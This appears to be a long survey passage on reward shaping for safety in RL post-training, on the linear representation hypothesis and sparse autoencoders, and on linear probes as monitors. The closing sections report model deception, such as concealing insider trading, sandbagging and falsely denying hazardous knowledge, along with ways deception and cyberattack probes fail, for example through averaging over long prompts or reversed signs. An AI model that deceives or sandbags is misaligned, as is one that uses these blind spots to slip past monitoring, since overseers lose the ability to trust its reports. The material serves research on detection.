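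A veto can cancel a reward but never add one. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compared a veto with an additive reward based on the same signal. Their image model had learned to add garbled text and to make illustrations look like photographs, so they built detectors for both faults. One version gave images an extra reward for avoiding the faults, while the other cancelled any positive reward for general appeal if an image had a fault.

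| Use of the detectors | Win rate with Arena's reward model | Win rate with PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Additive reward | 52.6% | 41.9% |
| Veto | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| None | 64.2% | 58.1% |

The win rates are against the original model, and each column uses a different reward model for general appeal. Ban and colleagues argue that an additive reward gives the model a new target to exploit, whereas a veto gives no reward for satisfying the detectors. However, the veto did not improve the overall win rate over training without detectors. Its advantage over the additive reward came from avoiding harm to the win rate, although a larger share of its wins was due to clean text. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

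### Conflicting reports on separate normalisation

Verma also tried normalising each reward separately and concluded that this diluted the correctness signal. These tests used Verma's own variant, group-decomposed policy optimization, which shares its acronym with the method of Liu and colleagues. None of its four versions beat the gated sum. One failed, one crashed or became unstable, one ran out of memory after about 213 steps, and one had learned nothing after about 250 steps.

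Normalising rewards separately before summing them can dilute the main one. Suppose correctness has a standard deviation of 1 and four independent minor rewards each have a standard deviation of 0.2. Correctness supplies 86% of the variance in a plain sum, but only 20% if a developer normalises all five rewards and weights them equally. Separate normalisation raises the influence of every reward with a small spread, including those the developer wanted to keep small, so the developer needs to choose the weights again.

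Verma blames correlations between the rewards, since good searching tends to improve both correctness and grounding but also incurs a larger search penalty. Positive correlation alone would not cancel the signal, because rewards that rise together reinforce each other, but the search penalty could cancel part of it by opposing them. *CorrGRPO* (2026) adjusts normalisation for correlated rewards, but this would not fix dilution. When combined with GDPO, the adjustment multiplies all advantages in a batch by the same factor, which leaves the balance between rewards unchanged.

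The experiments conflict less than the conclusions drawn from them. Liu and colleagues compared separate normalisation with normalising the total, on the same rewards. Verma compared separate normalisation with a sum that already had a correctness gate, and gives no benchmark scores for the four unsuccessful versions. Verma also argues that a gate makes separate normalisation unnecessary, but Liu and colleagues got their best AIME accuracy by combining the two. The type of task may not explain the difference either, since *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) also reports choosing their version of GDPO to train a search agent.

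The stronger evidence therefore supports separate normalisation when there are two or three rewards and all of them matter. It has little bearing on a reward with one main term and several minor ones. A fair test of that case would use the same gate for both methods and choose weights that give correctness the same share of the variance in both.

### Constraints with a learned multiplier

Another approach is to set a limit on harm instead of a weight for safety. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trains a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harmfulness. It then maximises the average reward r while keeping the average cost c at or below a limit d. To solve this problem, it uses the Lagrangian

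average of r − λ·(average of c − d)

where the multiplier λ is a number that cannot be negative. Training alternates between improving the language model and adjusting λ, which rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

The Lagrangian is still a weighted sum. The term λd is the same for every response, so at any moment the model trains on the reward r − λc. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) describes the method this way, and *BeaverTails* (2023) calls λ an adaptively optimised coefficient that controls the weighting of cost. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also process images, divides both terms by 1 + λ, so the weights on reward and cost are 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), which add up to one. When λ rises from 1 to 3, the weight on cost rises from 50% to 75%.

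*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi et al., 2026) proves that with a KL penalty, the best model for a given λ follows the usual RLHF formula, with r − λc as the reward. The model's average cost never rises as λ increases, so repeatedly halving a search interval finds the right value. A developer who happened to choose that weight at the outset would have the same target. The constraint lets developers state how much average harm they will accept without guessing which weight achieves it. It also solves the problem of scale, because doubling all the costs and the limit would halve the correct λ and leave the target unchanged.

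But low-cost responses can still compensate for high-cost ones, because the limit applies to the average. If cost is the negative of the safety score, the risky response from the earlier example has a cost of 2 and the balanced one has a cost of −0.5. A model that gives the risky response 20% of the time and the balanced one 80% of the time has an average cost of 0.4 − 0.4 = 0, which satisfies a limit of 0. Its average helpfulness is 1.2, compared with 0.5 for a model that always gives the balanced response, so the mixture scores higher on the constrained objective. If the starting model gives both responses equally often and β = 0.1, a λ of about 1.46 produces this mixture.

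A limit also needs a meaningful zero point, which comparisons alone cannot provide. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, point out that the cost model in *Safe RLHF* learns from comparisons as well as from "safe" and "unsafe" labels. Five responses provide ten comparisons but only five labels. In the paper's example, the comparisons push a safe response above the threshold because it is slightly less safe than the others. The researchers therefore train their own cost model on labels alone.

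They also replace the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty:

average of r − λ·max(average of c − d, 0)

The penalty disappears once the average cost is within the limit, so this objective is not a weighted sum. Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough λ keeps any excess over the limit below a chosen tolerance. Human judges preferred their model in about 60% of comparisons, on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the new cost model, rather than the penalty, may account for some of that improvement.

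The fixed penalty still applies to the average, as Pandit and colleagues note. Without a KL penalty, any λ above 1.4 would lead to the same mixture of 20% risky and 80% balanced responses. Pandit and colleagues consider a strict limit on every response too brittle, and Du and colleagues consider it hard to achieve with neural networks. A softer option is to penalise each response separately, with a reward of r − λ·max(c − d, 0). Responses earn nothing extra for being safer than the limit, so very safe responses cannot make up for harmful ones. The risky response would then score 4 − 2λ and the balanced one 0.5, so the balanced response would score higher for any λ above 1.75.

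## Whether models store concepts as directions

Researchers usually justify linear probes and steering vectors with the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks store concepts as directions in activation space. The idea comes from word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues found that the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" was close to the difference between those for "king" and "queen", so adding the man-to-woman difference to "king" gave a vector close to "queen".

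The evidence that models store concepts as directions has depended on the test used. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of word embeddings, GloVe, solved 75% of the word analogies in early tests but fewer than 30% on a larger benchmark. Use of the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" has still grown, from 2 new papers in 2022 to 447 in 2025, by the survey's count.

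### Weak and strong forms

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) separates two versions of the hypothesis that models store concepts as directions. The weak form holds that this is true of some or many of the concepts a network uses, and the strong form that it is true of all or nearly all of them. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative.

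The weak form is hard to refute because it covers only "some" concepts, so a defender can say that any counterexample isn't one of them. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify a model, a layer, a concept and a dataset.

Whether a model appears to store a concept as a direction can depend on how the concept is defined. Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy, but the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99% accuracy. A piece's colour depends on whether it belongs to the current player and on whose turn it is. These two factors interact, with the effect of each reversing when the other changes, so no weighted sum of them can give the colour.

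### Reading, adding and isolating

The hypothesis combines three claims about a concept:

- A weighted sum of an activation's entries can read it.
- Adding a vector to the activation can change it.
- That addition leaves other concepts alone.

Reading a concept from an activation may require a different vector from the one used to add it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) models an activation as a sum of representation vectors, one per concept, each multiplied by that concept's strength. Suppose "cat" has the representation vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) reads "cat" perfectly because its weighted sum is 1 for the cat vector and 0 for the happy vector. The probe (0, 1.25) likewise reads "happy" perfectly.

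Adding the representation vector (1, 0) to an activation raises the cat reading by 1 and leaves the happy reading unchanged. Adding the cat probe (1, −0.75) instead would raise the cat reading by 1.56 but lower the happy reading by 0.94, so the probe would be a poor choice for steering even though it measures the cat concept perfectly.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, explain why steering vectors and probes are different mathematical objects. If someone doubled the first entry of every activation, a steering vector's first entry would have to double to keep the same effect, while a probe's would have to halve. Converting one into the other requires an inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles, which the linear representation hypothesis doesn't specify.

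Lee and colleagues add that a successful probe shows only that the information is present. Later layers may not use it.

### Exact linearity in the last layer

The last step of a language model is exactly linear. The model has an output vector γ(y) for every word y and gives that word the score λ(x)·γ(y), where λ(x) is the final activation for a context x. A word's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so the log-odds of "queen" over "king" equal λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

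*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) builds a formal version of the hypothesis on this step. It defines a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as king/queen and man/woman for gender. The concept is linear in the output vectors if the difference between the two words' vectors, such as γ(queen) − γ(king), is a positive multiple of the same vector γ_W for every pair. The log-odds of the second word over the first are then a positive multiple of λ(x)·γ_W for every pair, so γ_W acts as a probe for the concept.

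Steering needs another vector, λ_W, which satisfies two conditions:

- λ_W·γ_W is positive.
- λ_W·γ_Z is zero for every concept Z that can vary independently of W.

For example, gender and language can vary independently because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Adding c·λ_W to the final activation changes the log-odds of "queen" over "king" in proportion to c without changing the log-odds of "roi" over "king". All three claims hold exactly under these definitions.

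The remaining problem is to find λ_W. Ordinary angles are no guide, because training determines only the products λ(x)·γ(y). Multiplying all output vectors by an invertible matrix A and all final activations by the inverse of A's transpose would leave every prediction unchanged but alter the angles. Park and colleagues therefore define a causal inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular. They show that it converts each γ_W into the matching λ_W. Their estimate is

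⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ · Cov(γ)⁻¹ · v, which gives λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹ · γ_W

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary. The formula assumes that independent concepts are uncorrelated in a word drawn at random from the vocabulary. Other inner products also meet the definition, and Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing among them.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* tests 27 concepts in the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, using pairs of words that differ in the concept. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words aligned much better than the differences between random pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part. In one example, adding the gender vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word, and adding it more strongly pushed "king" out of the top five. A sequel,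 *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extends the theory to categories such as "animal" that have no natural opposite.

Park and colleagues also found that most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but this is weak evidence. Two random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional activation space are also nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about ±0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that the same pattern appears practically everywhere, including where the theory predicts it should not. The steering results are better evidence, because steering along a random direction would not replace "king" with "queen".

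### Why the guarantee does not extend to earlier layers

The exactness of the last step is little evidence about the layers before it, because a vector added midway also changes what every later layer outputs, as John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*. Each layer begins by reading the stream linearly and ends by writing to it linearly, but Hewitt argues that this doesn't make the whole layer linear. What a layer writes depends non-linearly on what it read. The same objection applies to the logit lens, a tool that uses the final readout on a middle layer to see which word the model is likely to predict. This would be valid by design only if the last layer were a linear function of the middle one.

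A reward model's scoring layer computes a weighted sum of the final activation, so the reward splits exactly into one share per layer output if the scale set by the final normalisation is held fixed. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) computed these shares for two eight-billion-parameter reward models, using about 695 pairs of responses for each. Nadaf then swapped each layer's output between the better and the worse response and measured how much the reward changed. The rank correlation between the shares and the measured effects averaged −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

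A layer's exact share of the reward can differ from the effect of removing its output. Suppose one layer adds 2 points to the reward, and a later layer subtracts whatever the first one added. Their shares are 2 and −2, but removing the first layer's output would leave the reward unchanged.

Park and colleagues state explicitly that their theory does not cover intermediate layers. Yet Lee and colleagues find that probes and steering usually work best in those layers, and nobody has yet explained why. In one broad study of a 28-layer model, both worked best at layer 15.

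### Why training might produce directions

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified model of language to show how next-word training can lead a model to store concepts as directions. In this simplified model, every word is a combination of yes-or-no concepts, and a context determines some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" implies that the next word refers to royalty but doesn't determine its gender.

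Their first result concerns contexts that don't determine a concept of the next word, such as its gender. Suppose the trained model gives the concept the same log-odds in all of these contexts, whatever the word's other concepts are. This condition holds if the concepts are independent in the training data. Under this condition, the difference vectors for king/queen and man/woman have the same inner product with the final activation of every such context. The two vectors are therefore parallel except in directions orthogonal to all of these activations.

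Some contexts settle the concept. After "She is the", for example, "king" should have a probability of zero. This requires infinite log-odds, so training keeps pushing the scores of "king" and "queen" apart. Under this kind of loss, gradient descent, the standard training method, converges on the direction that separates contexts that settle the concept one way from those that settle it the other way by the widest margin. That direction is the same for every word pair, so the differences between paired words all end up parallel.

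The theorem covers only a simplified part of the training problem and, like Park and colleagues' theory, only the last layer. It gives a reason to expect directions at the output, but the middle layers need a separate explanation. Lee and colleagues take one clue from work by Merullo and colleagues, which found that linear relations tend to appear for pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and capitals, and tend to be absent for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives.

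### How many directions fit

A model probably needs far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, it can still store them as nearly perpendicular directions, because only a few concepts are active at once. Since the directions aren't exactly perpendicular, active concepts interfere with the readings of probes for other concepts. For example, if 20 other concepts are active and each adds 0.05 to a probe's reading, the probe reads 1 even though its own concept is absent.

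Garg and colleagues calculated how many dimensions are needed to store m concepts when at most k are active at a time. Constant factors are left out:

| Method of reading | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| Any method | k · log(m/k) is enough |
| Linear probes | At least (k²/log k) · log(m/k); k² · log m is enough |

In both cases, the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so lack of room doesn't count against the hypothesis. But linear probes need many more dimensions than the best non-linear methods when many concepts are active. Ignoring logarithmic factors, ten times as many active concepts would require about a hundred times as many dimensions with linear probes, and about ten times as many with the best non-linear methods. A network could therefore store concepts as a sum of directions that no linear probe can read accurately. These results describe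 what is possible, not how real models store concepts.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions without being told which concepts to look for. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of learned feature directions:

x ≈ b + f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + …

The direction dᵢ belongs to feature i, the coefficient fᵢ is the feature's strength, and b is a constant. The tool computes the strengths by applying a matrix to x and then setting negative values to zero. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on active features, so most strengths are zero for any given token. The reconstruction is additive by design, whether or not the network itself combines concepts by adding them.

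An autoencoder can reconstruct activations with low error without learning the true directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that even when all activations lie along one line, infinitely many autoencoders can reconstruct them perfectly if at least two features are allowed to be active. For example, a vector v of length 1 is the sum of two other vectors of length 1, each at 60 degrees to v. An autoencoder could learn those two instead of v. If v represents a concept, someone who removed one of the two to halve the concept would be left with a vector 60 degrees away from v.

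The sparsity penalty discourages that solution because v alone would need only one active feature, but the penalty can also favour the wrong answer. Smith imagines a model that stores three colours and three shapes as six directions. A large enough autoencoder could learn nine features, one for each coloured shape, which would hide the additive structure. Zhao points out that, without further assumptions, no method of this kind can reliably separate two features that always occur together.

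A high reconstruction error in a sparse autoencoder is also ambiguous evidence about whether the model stores concepts as directions. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) divides the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't. The predictable part seems to consist mostly of features that the autoencoder hasn't learned and features that are active too often to count as sparse. The rest seems to come mostly from the autoencoder itself.

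*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general autoencoders for the Gemma 2 9B model with autoencoders trained on clinical text. The clinical autoencoders left a smaller error, and a larger share of that error was non-linear. The paper interprets the remaining error as structure that is harder to capture, but if the autoencoder introduced this error, it is not evidence of how Gemma stores concepts.

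### Circles and curves

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) give the clearest counterexample to the idea that models store each concept as a single direction, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped the directions learned by sparse autoencoders and found groups in which the days of the week, or the months of the year, lie in order around a circle. They call such a feature irreducible, meaning that no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude, by contrast, could be stored as two separate directions.

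They then tested whether models use the circles, with questions such as which day is two days from Monday.

| Model | Weekday questions correct | Month questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task, so finding a circle doesn't prove that a model calculates with it. In the other two models, Engels and colleagues changed the activation's position on the circle to that of a different day or month and set the rest of the activation to its average value. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a question about that day or month.

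With a circle that Engels and colleagues had fitted to the weekday task's own prompts, the answer for the new day led the original answer at layer 8 of Mistral by an average of 2.58 in log-odds, or about 13 to 1. The circle from the autoencoder, which had not been trained on the task, still gave a lead of 2.01, or about 7 to 1. When they used both layer-8 circles at layer 6, the fitted one had almost no effect, while the autoencoder's gave a lead of 2.32. This is good evidence that the circle is part of how Mistral works and not a product of the fitting.

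The circles contradict only part of the hypothesis. Each lies in a plane, and two linear probes can read a day's position in that plane. Engels and colleagues accept that the circles are linear in this sense. But steering by a fixed vector can't move every day to the next one. On a circle of radius 1, the vector that takes Monday to Tuesday would take Thursday to a point 1.76 from the centre, at an angle between Wednesday and Thursday. Rotating the plane by 51 degrees would move every day to the next one, but a rotation, though linear, isn't the addition of a vector.

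Engels and colleagues found few such features that they could interpret, and they don't know whether more exist. Newer work suggests that curved arrangements also occur outside calendar concepts. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model predicted numbers from a bell curve, and the researchers tried to move the mean of its predictions from 300 to 500 by steering towards the activations for 700. When they steered in a straight line, the predictions were far too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Following the curve of the model's own activations kept the spread close to its original value.

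*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found the same contrast on several reasoning tasks. Straight paths passed through regions that activations don't normally occupy and produced unnatural outputs. *Curveball Steering* (2026) also proposes steering along curves.

Curved features also weaken the evidence from sparse autoencoders for the hypothesis. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that the autoencoders cover a curve with many local, partly redundant features. Each of these looks like a separate concept, and the reconstruction can be accurate even though no single direction represents the whole curve.

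### How far the strong form can be trusted

Some researchers suspect that networks are almost entirely linear inside. They point out that probes and steering often work, that removing a few directions can erase a concept, and that averaging the weights of two related models often gives a working model. If they are right, developers could find the direction for a concept such as deception and monitor or remove it. These researchers acknowledge a selection effect, because most searches use linear tools, which would miss anything that is not linear.

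Smith's main objection is that finding many linear features is poor evidence that a model contains nothing else. A model may also act on knowledge that it doesn't store as a feature. A chess program that searches 200 moves ahead may prefer one move to another because of the whole search, and the reason need not be stored in any single variable. A goal could work the same way. Many animals behave as if they were maximising their number of descendants, although nothing in their brains represents that aim.

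Smith also separates the strong form from the assumption that every direction has a simple meaning. For example, a direction might count how often the network has repeated an internal step, and that count would make sense only to someone who already understood the procedure. Even finding a direction that responds to Arabic text doesn't show how the network recognises Arabic.

How much these objections matter depends on the use. A developer who finds a direction for deception and confirms its effect by experiment needs only the weak form. A more ambitious plan, which Smith calls enumerative safety, needs the strong form. It involves listing all of a model's features and declaring the model safe if none is dangerous. If some dangerous behaviour has no direction of its own, even a complete list of directions would omit it.

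## Linear probes: reading a property by a weighted sum

Researchers usually find a direction for a property such as deception by training the weights of a linear probe on labeled activations. Using the probe while a model is running takes little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations. But many sets of weights can fit the same examples, and some of them give wrong or even reversed answers on new ones.

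### Two ways to choose the weights

Both standard probes start from contrasting examples. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, gave 306 true facts to Llama 3.1 8B twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after one to be deceptive. They removed the last five words of each fact, so that the text could still continue truthfully or falsely, and saved the activations for the remaining words. Those words are identical in both versions, so a probe can tell the versions apart only by the instruction's effect on the activations.

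The simpler probe is the difference of class means. It averages the activations of the positive examples, averages those of the negative examples, and uses the difference as its weights:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

A new activation x scores w·x. A threshold halfway between the two classes' average scores turns the score into a yes or no.

Logistic regression instead assumes that the log-odds of a positive label are a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant:

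P(positive) = σ(w·x + c)

As with a Bradley-Terry reward model, training minimises the average of −log P(correct label), so the examples that the probe gets most wrong have the most influence. Training adds a multiple of each positive example's activation to w and subtracts a multiple of each negative example's activation. Researchers usually rescale every entry to the same spread before training and add a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty matters because, with 4,096 entries per activation, some weighted sum will fit almost any labelling of 612 examples, including a random one.

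Difference of means and logistic regression treat noise differently. Suppose an activation has two entries, and the positive class averages 2 higher on both. Within each class, the entries are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. The difference of means weights them equally, and scores a random positive example above a random negative one 75% of the time. With enough data, logistic regression gives the noisier entry one sixteenth as much weight as the other, which raises the figure to 93%. This figure is called the AUROC and is usually written as a decimal, with 0.5 for random guessing.

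Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, connect the two approaches with one formula:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the covariance within the classes and I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives the direction of the difference of means, and a smaller λ corrects more for noise. The correction doesn't always help. Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression was better at detecting deception and high-stakes situations, but the difference of means was better at detecting sycophancy.

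### What high accuracy shows

A high AUROC on held-out examples shows that a weighted sum can recover the label from activations like these, but not that the model uses the direction defined by the weights. Sadeghi and Becker tested probes for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, and in every case the direction that best detected the property differed from the one that best changed the model's behaviour.

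A high AUROC also does not show that the probe has learned the intended property. *Rift* (2026) trained probes on honest answers and lies about 12 facts in each of three subjects: geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject had an AUROC of 1.000 on the other two. But the lies in all three subjects came from the same template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned to recognise it.

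Researchers have a reason to prefer linear probes, even though more flexible ones can fit more patterns. As *linear vs non linear probes for interpretability* argues, the more a probe can compute, the less its success reveals about the model. A large network used as a probe on first-layer activations might learn to spot false statements from the words alone, even if the model had not yet computed which statements were false.

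### The XOR problem

A probe can learn the wrong property even if every training label is correct. Suppose a researcher wants to detect whether a statement is true (property a), and the activations also reflect whether it contains the word "not" (property b). The model might store a third property as well, whether a differs from b. Logicians call this XOR, short for "exclusive or". In the simplest case, the activation is

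(a, b, s·d)

where a and b are 1 if the property holds and −1 if it doesn't, d is 1 if a and b differ and −1 if they match, and s is the strength of the third entry.

If no training statement contains "not", b is always −1 and d always equals a, so the first and third entries predict the label equally well. In statements with "not", b is 1 and d is the opposite of a. A probe that relied only on the third entry would therefore be right about every training statement but wrong about every statement containing "not".

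Actual probes would use both entries. The difference of means is (2, 0, 2s), and logistic regression with a penalty on the weights finds the same direction. The gap between the scores of true and false statements is then 4 + 4s² in training and 4 − 4s² once "not" appears:

| Strength of the XOR entry (s) | Gap without "not" | Gap with "not" | AUROC with "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
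| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 20 | −12 | 0 |

The narrow training data cause this failure. The weights (1, 0, 0) would give the correct value of a in every case, and the difference of means would give that direction if half of the true statements and half of the false ones contained "not". A nonlinear probe trained on the original data would be no safer, because a and d can't be told apart in those data. It could even compute the XOR itself from a and b, which no linear probe can do.

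LLaMA-2-13B seems to store such combinations, including some with no obvious use. Researchers gave it statements that began with either "Alice:" or "Bob:", and linear probes could tell almost perfectly whether a statement met exactly one of two conditions, beginning with "Alice:" or containing "not". The probes lost this ability when the researchers shuffled the model's weights, which shows that the model had learned to compute the combination.

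Still, a probe for truth trained only on "Alice:" statements worked well on "Bob:" statements, though probes transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones. Activations also varied less along the XOR direction than along the directions for the two original properties, which corresponds to an s below 1. This would explain why many probes still work when an unrelated property changes. But a developer can't rely on this without knowing which properties stayed constant in the training data, or how strongly the model combines them with the property the probe is meant to detect.

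### Averaging over tokens

A monitor needs one score for a whole text, but a probe gives one score per token. The usual solution is to average the token scores, which applies a second weighted sum to the results of the first. Suppose ten tokens in a prompt score 5 and another 1,000 score zero. The average is about 0.05, so a monitor with a threshold of 1 would miss the ten tokens. Using the maximum instead would give a score of 5, which is above the threshold.

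This explains a failure that Google DeepMind found while developing probes for Gemini. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, using prompts of fewer than 10,000 tokens. They then tested the probes on much longer prompts that contained whole code repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

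| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, highest window | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 4.76% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
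| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a detection prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The overall error covers nine test sets and gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. The researchers set each probe's threshold on short prompts, so the 99.13% reflects a threshold that no longer suited the scores, and the average may still have contained information.

The first two rows show that the main problem was how scores were combined across tokens, not the weighted sum within each token. Both probes learn their weights in the same way, from averaged scores. The first also uses a plain average to score new prompts, while the second keeps a running average in which each new token counts for half, and uses its highest value. This almost eliminated the missed attacks on long prompts, but the second probe flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, compared with 8% for the plain average.

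The maximum token score is prone to false alarms because every extra token is another chance of a high score. If one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 1% chance of a false alarm, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens will almost certainly cause one.

An attention probe passes each activation through a small neural network and then takes a weighted average over tokens, with learned weights that depend on the activations. The weights must add up to one, so the rest of a long prompt can still outweigh a short request. If each of ten suspicious tokens gets 1,000 times the weight of a harmless one, the ten together get 91% of the total weight in a prompt with 1,000 harmless tokens, but only 1.1% in a prompt with 900,000.

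The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests computes this kind of average within every window of ten tokens and takes the highest. A related design, MultiMax, finds the highest token score under each of several sets of weights and adds these scores. The AlphaEvolve probe came from an automated search in which a language model proposed new designs. All three were trained only on short prompts. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Either a better rule for combining tokens or more representative data could therefore fix the problem.

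Probes can also reduce the cost of running other monitors. When the selected probe passed its least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the error bars were wide. Google has since deployed probes based on this work.

The best rule depends on the texts. In Sadeghi and Becker's tests on answers to questions and customer reviews, scoring only the last token worked better than taking the maximum score across tokens, for both properties and in all three models. The last token's activation can summarise a short text because it depends on all the tokens before it.

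### Deception probes on new kinds of lies

Much of the recent work on deception probes responds to a promising result in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on facts preceded by instructions to be honest or deceptive, a design that Bajwa and Poesio later reused. The probe reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on more realistic deception, such as a model concealing insider trading. With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chats, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered it insufficient as a robust defence.

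*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) later tested probes of this type on more kinds of deception, using ten datasets and Gemma 2 9B. The original instructions gave an average AUROC of 0.689. The researchers then wrote many other pairs of instructions, some aimed at a particular type of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure. The best single probe raised the average to 0.721, and choosing the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797.

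The larger gain is biased upward because they chose each probe after seeing its results on that dataset. Still, the choice was not just luck, since a probe picked using half of a dataset also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. On artificial datasets with a known type of deception, the matching probe beat the original probe in 12 of 16 cases.

Linearity doesn't seem to have limited these probes, since linear probes trained on examples from the test dataset itself reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.5% for the choice of facts. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that deception takes several forms that need separate probes. The near-perfect results don't show whether separate probes are necessary, because they come from a different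 set of weights for each dataset. Training one linear probe on a mixture of all ten datasets would show whether a single direction could detect deception in all of them.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compares linear and nonlinear probes trained on a mixture that includes fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. It tests them on four kinds of lies from Liars' Bench, a collection of deceptive responses by open-weight models. The averages below cover two layers of Mistral Small 3.1 24B.

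| Probe | Training data | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Other lies | 0.47 |
| Difference of means | Other lies | 0.41 |
| Classifier with separate directions for truth and negation | Other lies | 0.48 |
| Quadratic classifier | Other lies | 0.42 |
| Logistic regression after a follow-up question | Other lies | 0.41 |
| Logistic regression after a follow-up question | The same kind of lies | 0.93 |

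The quadratic classifier adds products of pairs of entries to the weighted sum, so it can represent interactions that a linear probe can't. The added products did not help on Mistral. On Gemma 2 27B, the quadratic classifier scored 0.54 against 0.35 for logistic regression on one kind of lie, but the two scores differed by no more than 0.03 on each of the other three.

The clearest comparison is between the last two rows, which differ only in their training data. In both, the researchers asked the model whether its last response was deceptive, supplied the answer "No", and trained a linear probe on the final token. The AUROC rises from 0.41 to 0.93. A weighted sum could therefore detect these lies, but training on the other lies produced the wrong weights.

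Some of the scores are far below chance. On responses in which Mistral falsely denied having hazardous knowledge, logistic regression scored 0.14 at one layer and 0.13 at the other, so it usually rated the honest responses as more deceptive. A forum post, *cross dataset transfer evaluation of deception probes*, describes the same reversal in five smaller models. Probes trained on role-played lies scored below 0.28 on sandbagging (deliberately performing badly on a test). Reversing the sign of the probes' outputs would raise these results to between 0.73 and 0.84, but someone would need labelled examples to know that the sign was wrong.

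The XOR problem could produce such reversals if the model stores a combination of deception and some feature of the setting that never varied in training. An ordinary correlation could too. For example, if fabricated claims in the training data tend to be detailed and confident, a probe may score confident statements as more deceptive and so classify a vague denial as honest. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to vary the suspected feature independently of deception.

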